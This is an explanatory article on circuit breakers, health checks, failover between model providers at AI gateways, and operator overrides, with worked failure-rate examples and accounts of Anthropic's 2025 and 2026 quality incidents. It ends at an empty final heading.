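# Circuit breakers for AI systems: automatic activation, independent health checks and the authority to override

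## How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker for an AI system measures whether an AI component is working, stops sending it work once the measurements cross a set limit, and passes that work to something else or refuses it. The idea comes from ordinary software, and the name comes from the electrical breaker that interrupts the current in a building when there is a fault. Michael Nygard popularised the software version in his book *Release It!*, as Martin Fowler notes in *Circuit Breaker* (2014). Semicolony's glossary entry *Circuit breaker* traces the term to that book, which it dates to 2007.

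A kill switch, by contrast, shuts a system down, usually at a person's command and usually without a backup to take over the work. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) describes a different mechanism, a training method that alters a model's internal representations so that harmful output is interrupted inside the model, without an outside mechanism to cut the model off.

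### Closed, open, half-open

A shop might run an AI support chat that forwards each customer's question to a model hosted by another company. If the model begins to fail, some requests return an error and others hang until they time out. Without a circuit breaker, the shop's software keeps calling the model, and every hanging call holds some memory, a thread and perhaps a database connection. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that such blocked calls can use up resources that unrelated parts of the application need. The model's failure may then also take down the shop's order-tracking page.

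A breaker sits between the shop's software and the model and is in one of three states. The states' names can seem backwards at first because they come from electrical work, where a closed circuit carries current and an open one does not.

While the breaker is **closed**, every question goes through to the model and the breaker records whether the call succeeded. The rule for leaving this state varies. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation of a library for Java programs, gives a default under which the breaker looks at the last 100 calls and trips when at least half of them have failed. If the support model has been answering every call and then fails completely, the breaker trips on the fiftieth failed call. The library also requires a minimum number of calls, again 100 by default, before it computes a failure rate, so 99 failures in a row straight after a restart would not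 trip the breaker. These defaults prevent a few unlucky calls from tripping the shop's breaker, but they also make it slow to react when there are few questions. At twenty questions an hour overnight, fifty failures take two and a half hours to accumulate.

Fowler's simplest version counts failures since the last success and trips at five. It reacts much sooner to a model that has stopped working, but a model that failed on every second call would never trip it, because each success resets the count to zero. He suggests tripping on the frequency of errors in such cases, with different limits for different kinds of error if needed.

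Once the breaker is **open**, calls fail immediately without reaching the model. The customer gets whatever substitute the shop has arranged, and the model's host no longer receives traffic it could not handle. A timer also starts, which Resilience4j sets to 60 seconds by default.

When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes **half-open** and lets a few calls through as a trial. It limits the number because a service that is just recovering may fail again under its full load. By default, Resilience4j lets ten calls through and closes the breaker if fewer than half of them fail. Microsoft describes a stricter rule in which one failed trial call reopens the breaker and restarts the timer, and only a set number of consecutive successes closes it. Under either rule, the trial calls are real questions from the shop's customers.

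### What counts as a failure

All of this depends on the health check, the measurement behind the count. A passive check uses live traffic, while an active check sends its own test requests. According to Kong's *Health checks and circuit breakers*, the documentation of a gateway that spreads requests over several servers, passive checks add no traffic, whereas active ones need a known address to probe but can also show when a server has recovered. Haynes (2023), writing about the web server NGINX, points out that an active check can also detect an unhealthy server before any user's request to it fails.

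A second distinction, between shallow and deep checks, matters more for AI. A shallow check tests whether the component responds, and a deep check tests whether the response is correct. (Cloud engineers often use these terms differently. In Haken's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, a shallow check covers the machine itself and a deep check also covers the databases and services it depends on.) Shallow checks are enough for much ordinary software. Microsoft says a basic probe of whether an application can process requests is sufficient for many apps.

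Suppose instead that the shop's model keeps running, but after an update its answers wrongly state that customers may return sale items. Every answer arrives within two seconds with the web's standard success code. This is a silent failure, which a shallow check will never catch. In Kong's scheme, a success code adds one to the success counter and clears the failure counters, so a run of wrong answers even erases the record of the few requests that did fail visibly. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from its engineers' book on running large services, explains that a load balancer can do a decent job of catching outright errors, but only end-to-end tests of the whole system can detect a successful response with the wrong content.

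Deep checks can be active or passive. An active check for the shop would ask the model a question with a known answer every few minutes ("Can I return a sale item?") and compare the reply with the policy. This takes few resources and is fairly reliable, but it only tests questions that somebody thought to write down. A passive check would grade the answers that real customers receive, using fixed rules, a member of staff or a second AI model. This covers what people really ask, but a new question has no stored answer to compare with the reply, so the grader has to make a judgement and can be wrong.

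A more thorough check can also cause problems. Haken describes servers whose health checks include a query to a shared database. When the database falters briefly, every server fails its check at once, and an automatic process starts replacing machines that have nothing wrong with them. Service may then take longer to return than if the process had done nothing. For a related design, in which a program removes unhealthy servers automatically, he recommends limiting removals, for example to one server a minute, and alerting a person if the program tries to exceed the limit.

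### Fallback and reset

After the breaker trips, the simplest fallback is an error message asking the customer to try again later. Microsoft's guide also lists returning a default or cached answer, using an alternative operation that attempts the same task, and recording requests to replay once the service is back. Fowler's examples are a card payment that waits in a queue and a page that shows slightly stale data. In the support service, a stored answer would work for questions about opening hours but would mislead anyone asking where a parcel is. The shop could switch to another model, a menu of fixed replies, or its own staff. Staff would probably give the best answers, but they would reach capacity first, because a team sized for the few questions the model cannot handle could not answer all of them.

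When every server behind Amazon's load balancer fails its health check, leaving no fallback, the balancer "fails open" and sends traffic to all of them. Haken explains that a server that may be faulty is considered better than none. (An open circuit breaker, by contrast, stops traffic.) Failing open is a sensible last resort for a web page, but if an AI is giving confident wrong advice on refunds, it may be better for it to refuse to answer.

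A breaker can return work to the component automatically or only when a person authorises the reset. Someone has to reset an electrical breaker by hand at the panel. Fowler calls that reasonable in buildings but notes that a software breaker can use trial calls to check whether the service works again. Microsoft warns that a breaker that stays open too long turns users away from a healthy service, while one that tries again too soon can switch back and forth between open and closed. It recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary a great deal. Kong's passive checks can never re-enable a server that has been cut off, because it receives no traffic to judge it by. An operator has to report the server healthy or add an active check.

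Automatic reset has every weakness of the health check it relies on. If a deep check has tripped the breaker because of the wrong refund advice, and the half-open trial only tests whether the model replies, the model will pass and go back to misinforming customers. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* mentions a variant in which the recovered service itself sets the breaker to closed. This can save time after an overload, but after a silent failure it would let the component whose output was in doubt close its own breaker.

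### Two directions of override

AWS and Fowler both want operators to be able to override the breaker. An override can be a forced stop, in which an operator cuts off a component that the breaker registers as healthy, or a forced run, in which an operator keeps a component in service, or returns it to service, while the breaker registers it as failing.

Resilience4j provides both as special states. FORCED_OPEN denies every call. DISABLED and METRICS_ONLY both allow every call, but only METRICS_ONLY keeps recording measurements. None of these states expires on a timer, so an override that somebody sets during an emergency and then forgets stays in force. Microsoft's guide describes a milder kind of forced run, the manual reset, in which an administrator closes the breaker and sets the failure count to zero. The breaker will still trip again if the failures continue.

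Stopping the model by mistake and forcing it to run by mistake carry different risks. If an engineer at the shop stops the model by mistake, customers get the fallback, some of them complain within minutes, and the harm is roughly the difference in quality between the model and its substitute. If she forces the model to run because she mistakes a real alarm for a false one, customers keep receiving bad answers and the breaker can't stop the model. If she chose DISABLED over METRICS_ONLY, the breaker also stops recording the failures, so she loses the evidence most likely to change her mind.

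That is a reason to make forced runs harder to order than forced stops, but only if the fallback is tolerable. If an automatic system is steering something that cannot simply halt, a mistaken stop may do as much damage as a mistaken run. Ruling out forced runs altogether also has a drawback, because health checks sometimes raise false alarms, as with Haken's healthy servers.

### Independence

A breaker protects anyone only if its check still works when the AI does not. Independence is the property that whatever makes the AI fail does not also disable the check or the fallback. For the check, a short formula shows how much this is worth. Let *f* be the share of requests on which the AI fails, *b* the share of those failures that also disable the check, and *m* the share of the remaining, ordinary failures that the check misses anyway. Then, as a share of all requests,

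**uncaught failures = f × (b + (1 − b) × m)**

The first term in the brackets covers failures that also disable the check, all of which get through. The second covers the remaining failures, which get through only when the working check misses them. If *b* is zero, the formula reduces to *f* × *m*, the ordinary rule for two independent events both occurring.

Suppose the support model fails on 1% of requests, which makes 10,000 failures in a million. The number that nobody catches is then:

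| Failures that also disable the check (b) | Check misses 5% of ordinary failures | Check misses 1% of ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,450 | 1,090 |
| 20% | 2,400 | 2,080 |

An operator that assumed independence when *b* was actually 20% would expect 500 uncaught failures and get 2,400. Cutting the check's miss rate for ordinary failures from 5% to 1% would reduce the total only to 2,080, and even a check that caught every ordinary failure would let 2,000 through. Halving *b* to 10%, with the miss rate still at 5%, would reduce the total to 1,450.

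The breaker can fail to trip for the same reason. Suppose the breaker trips at a 50% failure rate and the model answers 60% of questions wrongly. A fully independent check that misses 5% of wrong answers registers a failure rate of 57%, so the breaker opens, but with *b* at 20% the check registers 45.6% and the breaker stays closed.

Safety engineers have studied this problem for decades as common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. He remarks that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. In one of his examples, solids plug a tap shared by two pressure sensors, and both fail to detect high pressure. The failures need not happen at the same time, since damp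 air in a room may ruin its gas detectors one after another over a long period. Similarly, a check can stop working weeks before the AI fails.

In the shop, the support model and the model that grades it might rely on the same document. If both read an outdated returns policy, the grader will approve the very answers it should reject. A common provider, a common cloud region or similar training could also make them fail together. Researchers can measure how often two AI models err on the same question. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, study the equivalent problem for redundant software in digital control systems, and they too emphasize finding what makes the copies fail together.

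The *b* in the formula is closely related to the engineers' beta factor, the fraction of an item's failures that come from a common cause. Rausand reports that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, yields values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of industrial safety systems and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements. Those figures describe equipment that engineers have deliberately separated, and there is no obvious reason why one language model grading another should do as well. The 20% above is only illustrative. Good estimates are hard to get even in industry because common-cause failures are rare, but Zio (2025) warns in lecture slides that leaving these failures out leads to gross underestimation of risk.

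Rausand also makes a criticism of the beta factor that applies to the formula. If the total failure rate is held constant, any reduction in shared failures appears as an increase in independent ones. Real repairs often reduce shared failures without adding independent ones. When the shop corrects its returns policy, the wrong answers stop and the grader's blind spot disappears, so *f* and *b* fall together.

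Three questions therefore apply to any breaker, whether it protects a chat window, an aircraft or a stock exchange. What makes it activate automatically? Can the check that triggers it fail together with the AI it monitors? Who may override it, or restart the system after it trips?

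## Switching between model providers at a gateway

A model gateway is a server that passes requests from a company's applications to the outside companies that host AI models, and returns their answers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. It also controls which models each user may call, records the cost of each call and moves traffic when a provider has a problem. Since every request goes through the gateway, it is a natural place for a circuit breaker. The shop from the previous section could put one there and switch providers without changing its chat software.

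### One request through Salesforce's gateway

Businesses use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to run AI agents for customer service and similar work. Many of its models come from OpenAI, and Microsoft hosts the same models on its Azure cloud. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes how the gateway switches between OpenAI and Azure. Salesforce says large language models have at least one or two outages a quarter.

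Suppose a customer asks an Agentforce agent where her parcel is, and the gateway sends the request to OpenAI. If OpenAI returns an error from a specified list, the gateway sends the request to the same model on Azure, and the customer gets her answer a little later. Salesforce calls this a soft failover. It applies only to that request, so the next customer's question goes to OpenAI again.

If a call returns neither an answer nor an error within a set time, the gateway starts a second call while the first is still running. It uses whichever answer comes first and cancels the other call.

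The breaker works on the traffic as a whole. If 40% or more of the calls to OpenAI fail within a 60-second window, the gateway stops trying OpenAI and sends everything to Azure. The circuit resets after 20 minutes "if OpenAI recovers". Both steps are automatic. Salesforce does not explain how the gateway determines that OpenAI has recovered, so the reset may depend on trial calls (the half-open state) or on a separate test.

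The errors on Salesforce's list are the HTTP status codes 401, 403 and 404 and the server errors that begin with 5. Triton AI's *Errors and retries*, the documentation of a university gateway, defines 401 as a missing or invalid key, 403 as a key without access to the resource, 404 as a route or model that does not exist, and 500 to 504 as a failure at the gateway or provider. The first three often point to a mistake in the caller's own setup, but switching still makes sense because a key that OpenAI rejects doesn't affect the separate account at Azure. The list leaves out code 400, an invalid request, which would probably fail at Azure too.

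The list also omits code 429, which means the caller has exceeded a request limit. Elsewhere in the same post, Salesforce refers to 4xx errors in general, which would include 429. The difference matters because an overloaded provider may reject calls with a 429 instead of a server error.

### Working through the 40% rule

If the gateway handles a steady 100 requests a second and the window rolls forward continuously, the window holds 6,000 requests. If OpenAI goes down completely, failures reach 40% of the window after 24 seconds, by which time 2,400 calls have failed.

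In a partial outage the breaker takes longer. If a share *p* of calls fails from some moment on, and none failed before, the time to trip is

**t = 24 / p seconds, provided that p is at least 0.4**

When half of all calls fail, the breaker trips after 48 seconds. It trips at 2,400 failures in both cases, because that is 40% of the window.

Salesforce does not specify whether the window rolls. If the gateway instead counted in separate one-minute blocks and checked each block at its end, a total outage would trip the breaker after 24 to 84 seconds, depending on when in the minute the outage began. Calls that hang add further delay, because they do not count as failed until they time out. LiteLLM's *config_settings*, a reference page for that gateway's options, gives a default timeout of 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes.

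Most customers would get an answer even during those 24 seconds, because the gateway sends each failed request to Azure individually. The breaker spares them the wasted first call to OpenAI, which helps only a little if OpenAI rejects calls instantly but a lot if every call hangs for half a minute first.

At 100 requests a second, a lasting failure rate of 30% never trips this breaker. About 1,800 calls would fail every minute, or 2.6 million a day, and the gateway would keep trying OpenAI first for each request, so someone would have to notice the problem. Salesforce has built a dashboard for this kind of monitoring, replacing manual checks of each provider's status information. The title of its account, *Detecting OpenAI AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes*, indicates the time scale.

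With little traffic the rule has the opposite fault. Take a gateway that handles 10 requests a minute, of which 10% fail for harmless reasons, independently of one another. Four failures among ten requests are enough to trip the breaker, and the chance of at least four is

**P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) ≈ 1.3%**

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three failures. A day has 1,440 one-minute windows, so about 18 of them would cross the limit by luck alone. A 20-minute reset makes each of these false alarms expensive. On average the breaker would stay closed for 78 minutes and then open for 20, which comes to about 15 trips and nearly five hours a day on the fallback, with nothing wrong at OpenAI. And a 30% failure rate, which never trips the breaker at high volume, would cross the limit in about a third of these small windows.

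Requiring a minimum number of requests would reduce false alarms. If the gateway used the last 20 requests instead of the last minute, the chance of a false alarm in any block of 20 would fall to about 0.04%, or roughly one every three days. The added delay would be modest, since in a total outage the breaker would trip after eight failures (48 seconds) instead of four (24 seconds). Salesforce doesn't mention a minimum in its description, although a service of its size may rarely need one.

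### How other gateways trip and reset

LiteLLM counts each deployment's failed calls instead of measuring the share that fail. A deployment is one model at one host under one account. According to LiteLLM's *Router*, a deployment that fails more than a permitted number of calls in a minute goes into a "cooldown", during which the gateway sends it no requests. The default number is zero, so one failure is enough. This rule reacts very quickly to an outage but ignores call volume. Taken literally, a deployment handling 100 requests a second with a 1% error rate would be in service for about a second before the next cooldown.

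The cooldown ends on a timer, and the documentation describes no trial stage. *Router* gives the default length as 60 seconds, while LiteLLM's *Health Check Driven Routing* gives 5 seconds, so it is safer for operators to set it explicitly. Operators can also set a separate limit for each kind of error. The sample settings in *config_settings* allow 10,000 rate-limit errors but only 10 authentication errors and 20 internal server errors. The higher allowance for rate-limit errors is sensible because a rate limit, unlike a bad key, clears by itself.

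These counts come from live traffic. LiteLLM also offers an active check, which is off by default. LiteLLM describes it as a real request to each model, with the default prompt "test from litellm" and a reply limit of 16 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Once turned on, the check runs every 300 seconds by default. The first failed check removes a deployment until it passes a later one, unless the operator has set limits by error type.

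Combining the two can leave the active checks unable to trip the breaker on their own. Under those limits, failed checks add to a counter that expires when the cooldown ends. If the operator allows one failure but leaves the cooldown at 5 seconds and the interval between checks at 300 seconds, the counter returns to zero before every check. LiteLLM advises making the cooldown longer than the interval between checks.

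Traefik, another gateway, also uses the share of calls that fail, as Salesforce does. In the example in *AI Gateway Failover*, requests go first to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Mistral Large and then Mistral Small as fallbacks. The breaker trips if more than 30% of responses are server errors or more than 10% of calls end in a network error. While open, it returns code 503 for each request, which makes the gateway try the next model. After 30 seconds, traffic returns gradually over another 20 seconds.

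In Traefik's example, a rate-limit error (code 429) sends that request to the next model but does not count towards the breaker. If OpenAI rejected every call with a 429, the breaker would stay closed and each request would still go to OpenAI first and fail. Traefik suggests an optional condition that trips the breaker when the slowest 5% of calls take more than ten seconds, but quick rejections would not meet it either.

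AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests thresholds for every outside service an AI agent depends on, and recommends adjusting them to each service's reliability.

| Design | Trips when | Return to service |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 40% or more of calls fail in 60 seconds | After 20 minutes, if OpenAI has recovered |
| LiteLLM, cooldown | More failures in a minute than allowed (default 0) | When the timer ends, after 60 or 5 seconds by default |
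| Traefik, example | Over 30% server errors or over 10% network errors | After 30 seconds, then gradually over 20 |
| AWS, example for agents | 50% errors in 60 seconds, or 5 timeouts in a row | A recovery attempt every 30 seconds |

Salesforce's breaker stays open 40 times as long as the one in Traefik's example. The choice of fallback may explain part of the difference. Salesforce switches to the same model at another host, so customers lose little by staying there for 20 extra minutes. Traefik's example moves them to a different and possibly weaker model. Salesforce also wants to avoid "flip-flopping" when a provider has only partly recovered.

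### Retries and fallback capacity

Retrying a call can get past an isolated error, but it adds load to a provider that is already overloaded. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* retries a call three times on each group of models before it moves to the next group. One question can therefore produce four calls to the first group and four to the second. If the shop's own software also sends the question three times before it gives up, the total is 24 calls. LiteLLM waits longer before each successive retry after a rate-limit error, but it retries generic errors immediately. Salesforce's parallel calls carry a milder version of this risk, because if both go to a provider that is slow from overload, they can double its load.

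A breaker protects the failing provider from this, but the traffic then moves to the fallback. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, a July study of what happens to a conversation when a gateway changes provider, ran into the problem while building their test. They were running 100 conversations at once, and their fallback was Google's Gemini on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. When the main provider failed, all 100 requests moved to Gemini together. Gemini accepted a few and rejected the rest with code 429. The rejected requests were all retried together after exactly two seconds. A hundred requests every two seconds is 3,000 a minute, 200 times the limit, so the limit never cleared. Eventually the test system ran out of network connections and crashed.

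Engineers call this a retry storm. Pandey and Singh's remedy was exponential backoff with jitter, in which the wait roughly doubles after each attempt and includes a random part:

**wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + u) seconds**

Here *a* is the number of earlier retries and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is one to two seconds, the second two to three, the third four to five, and every wait from the sixth onwards is 30 seconds. The random part keeps the requests from all arriving at the same time.

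Pandey and Singh overstate their case by calling this both necessary and sufficient. Even at one attempt every 30 seconds, 100 waiting requests make 200 attempts a minute, when the limit is 15. Under any schedule, the last customer would wait at least six minutes. The final evaluation also used Anthropic's Claude instead of Gemini, so it does not show that backoff alone would have made the original setup work.

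The fallback therefore needs enough capacity before the outage begins. Infosys' *Load Balancing Fallback* describes a default fallback with a quota of more than 3 million tokens a minute as suitable and one with 100,000 as unsuitable. At 100 requests a second and an assumed 500 tokens each, traffic comes to 3 million tokens a minute. The larger quota would just cover that, while the smaller one would serve about one request in thirty.

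Azure may reject calls even when a customer is well within its quota. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site discusses a customer who received 429 errors while using about 18,000 tokens a minute of a 3-million quota. According to the answer, shared deployments also reject calls when total demand is high. If OpenAI goes down, other companies with the same arrangement will probably switch to Azure within the same few minutes, so the fallback is likely to be busiest when Salesforce needs it.

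Legal and administrative rules further limit the choice of fallback. Salesforce notes that many clients require their traffic to stay within certain jurisdictions, so they may be unable to use spare capacity on another continent. By default, LiteLLM runs a fallback only if the caller has permission to use the second model and enough budget left to pay for it. Otherwise, the customer gets an error even though a working model is available.

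The same problem can arise inside the gateway. LiteLLM keeps rate-limit counts and cached data in Redis, a fast shared data store, and turns to its main database when Redis fails. Jaffer (2026) explains in *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* that a slow Redis is worse than one that is down, because calls to it don't fail at once. Instead, 100 copies of the gateway may each wait 30 seconds and then turn to the database together, putting 100 times the normal load on it and causing both the database and the gateway to fail. To prevent this, LiteLLM put a breaker around Redis that opens after five failures and makes one trial call after 60 seconds.

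Operators can test some of this in advance. Bansal and Gudetee describe a Salesforce service that imitates model providers, simulates outages and has tested traffic above 24,000 requests a minute. Such a service can test whether the gateway switches correctly, but not whether the real Azure has spare capacity. AWS recommends injecting failures every quarter in a non-production environment. LiteLLM advises making the fallback fail as well, to confirm that the caller then gets an error rather than endless retries.

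### What the fallback shares with the model it replaces

Salesforce's fallback runs the same OpenAI model on Azure, so it does not depend on OpenAI's servers. Instructions written for the model should work the same way on Azure, and customers should notice little change. But if the model gives wrong refund advice, the copy on Azure will probably give it too. The breaker would not trip in that case anyway, because the answers raise no error.

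Switching to a different model avoids this weakness but creates compatibility problems. LiteLLM reports an incident of about three hours on 13 February 2026, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent requests with experimental settings that only Anthropic accepted. LiteLLM passed these settings unchanged to other hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, which rejected the requests. An operator who has never tested the second route will discover any such incompatibility during an outage.

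Adding another fallback model gives almost no extra protection against a general outage if it relies on the same provider as the previous fallback. In Traefik's example, the second and third models have different names and sizes, but the gateway reaches both at the same Mistral address with the same key, so an outage at Mistral or a revoked key would disable both. The third model helps only when the problem is confined to the second, Mistral Large. A third model from a different company would give more protection against a general outage.

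### Keeping the conversation

A switch can also succeed technically and still fail the user. Pandey and Singh begin with an eleven-second outage. The gateway switched to a second provider and every health check passed, but the user had to start again because the new model had received none of the earlier conversation.

ContinuityBench tests whether, after a switch between providers, the new model can answer a question about something the user said earlier. It contains 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 turns. In the first turn the user mentions a distinctive fact, such as a preference for Thai food. Unrelated talk follows, and in the last turn the user asks about the fact. The test then makes the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, fail, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet has to answer. One version of the gateway sends Claude only the last question, and the other sends the whole conversation. The two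 versions differ in a single line of code. GPT-4o judged the answers that did not contain the fact word for word. In a trial beforehand, its judgments matched human labels on 19 of 20 examples.

Each version made 750 switches over five runs. The gateway that sent the whole conversation got the fact right 744 times (99.2%), and the other never did. In the six failures, Claude received the whole conversation but left out a detail, such as the day in a date. Sending the history added 59 milliseconds on average, although the 95th percentile of the difference was 13.6 seconds. Pandey and Singh attribute most of the variation to the providers' response times.

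The design of the weaker version all but guarantees the zero, because a model that never received the word "Thai" cannot report it. Pandey and Singh present that version as the industry standard, but they also say that LiteLLM forwards the identical request and that each request in OpenAI's usual format already contains the full conversation. A gateway that resends such a request unchanged, as Traefik's also does, keeps the history. The loss they measured would occur if the gateway shortened the request or if only the failed provider stored the history. Pandey and Singh both work at Metriqual, which runs a gateway that keeps conversation history.

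The 99.2% figure should also have a wider confidence interval than the published 98.3% to 99.6%, because the 750 switches are the same 150 conversations repeated five times. If the sample is taken to be one typical run, with one failure in 150, the same method gives 96.3% to 99.9%.

The study's account of what went wrong during development may be more useful to someone building a gateway. An early version kept all conversation histories in one shared store. It worked almost perfectly with 5 conversations at a time, but with 100 the success rate fell to about 28% because pieces of one conversation ended up in another. Pandey and Singh fixed this by giving each conversation its own copy. In a live service, the same error would show one customer's words to another.

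Some information is lost even when the gateway forwards the whole request. Some models return their intermediate reasoning in encrypted form, for the application to send back on the next turn. Another provider cannot decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes it, keeps a readable summary in some formats, and leaves the new model to reason again from scratch. Salesforce adjusts how many turns of a conversation it passes to the new model. A failure partway through an answer is harder to handle, because the customer may already have read the first part. LiteLLM warns against assuming that a fallback can restart such an answer without the customer noticing, and ContinuityBench did not test this case.

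AWS advises telling users whenever a fallback lowers quality. The shop could add a line such as "You may need to repeat your order number" with almost no effort.

### Forcing the circuit open or closed

AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* lets system administrators override the circuit breaker and shows one way to implement this. The sample design keeps a table with a record and an expiry time for each failing service. Calls to a service fail immediately until its record expires. Administrators can keep the circuit open by setting the expiry time in the future, or close it by setting the time in the past.

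A forced opening therefore ends by itself, though the guide sets no limit on how far ahead the end time may be. After a forced closing, if the next call still fails after its retries, the system writes a new record and the circuit opens again. Microsoft's manual reset has the same limitation. LiteLLM's disable_cooldowns setting does last, switching off cooldowns for all models until somebody changes it back.

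A company still has to decide which permissions make someone an "administrator". AWS does not specify whether the same people should hold both powers or whether closing a circuit against the evidence should need a second person's approval. In the sample design, any person or program that can write to the table can use either power.

AWS asks for a record of calls that fail while the circuit is open, but not of who changed the expiry time or why. Its sample design also deletes expired records automatically, so the table keeps no history. For every request, LiteLLM records whether a fallback served it and which model the caller requested. An operator can use these entries to reconstruct what the gateway did, but not to identify who changed a setting.

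An expiry time prevents a forgotten override from lasting forever, but it can also end an override that is still needed. Suppose an engineer at the shop distrusts a provider and sets its circuit to stay open until the end of the month. Traffic will then return to that provider whether or not anyone has looked into the problem.

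## Faulty answers from a service that looked healthy

The breakers at these gateways count failed calls. For several weeks in August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models answered calls as usual, but some of the answers were much worse than they should have been. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping infrastructure faults. The first began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix for it on 4 September.

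Failures that produce errors get attention much sooner. On 16 June 2026, at 17:23 UTC, calls to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the error rate reached about 10%. Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later and declared the incident over at 19:32, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). An error rate of 10% would not trip Salesforce's breaker, but it is visible on a graph of errors.

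### The three faults of August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers use it through Anthropic's API (the interface their software calls) or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

The first fault was a routing error. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming feature that would let the Sonnet 4 model read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The fix of 4 September reached all of Anthropic's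 own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the servers with Google's chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The disruption to Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

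The third fault was harder to find. To write each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate and draws one at random from the most likely. On Google's chips, Anthropic found the most likely candidates with a fast approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). A December 2024 patch for a related bug had been masking the problem. In late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers rewrote the code and removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the original cause. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, though it never reproduced the bug there.

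### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and deploys changes to a small "canary" group of users first, but these measures did not stop the three faults.

Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A programming benchmark typically records only whether the finished code works. If the model writes a syntax error and then corrects it, the benchmark still records a success, though a user would have waited longer for the result.

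Spot checks cover too few requests to find a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an engineer who tries 20 prompts has about a 15% chance of reaching a wrong server even once, and may not recognise the answer as bad.

Anthropic does not explain why the canary groups failed to reveal the faults, but the faults suggest some reasons. The routing error had been live for 24 days when the load-balancing change made it worse, and engineers testing such a change would probably look for overloaded servers, not poor answers. The third fault depended on batch sizes that a small group of users might never have produced. It also depended on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

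Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

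Privacy rules slowed the investigation further, because they limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. A detailed complaint could therefore contain evidence that Anthropic's staff had no other way to see. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

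### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code again complained of declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API worked normally throughout, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were unaffected.

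On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the screen appear frozen for some users. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately and explained it in a dialog box in the product. Users disliked the result, but most kept the new default, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April. A health check could have measured the drop in intelligence, but Anthropic already knew of a slight drop from its own tests and had accepted it.

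The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the code deleted it on every later turn of that session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, then made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

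On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends with each request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

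A check that called only the API would have passed on every day of this period, because it would have bypassed the code, settings and prompt that caused the problems. Many of Anthropic's staff were partly in the same position because they used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one. In both years, people withdrew the faulty changes after an investigation, and neither postmortem mentions an automatic trip.

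### How many probes it takes

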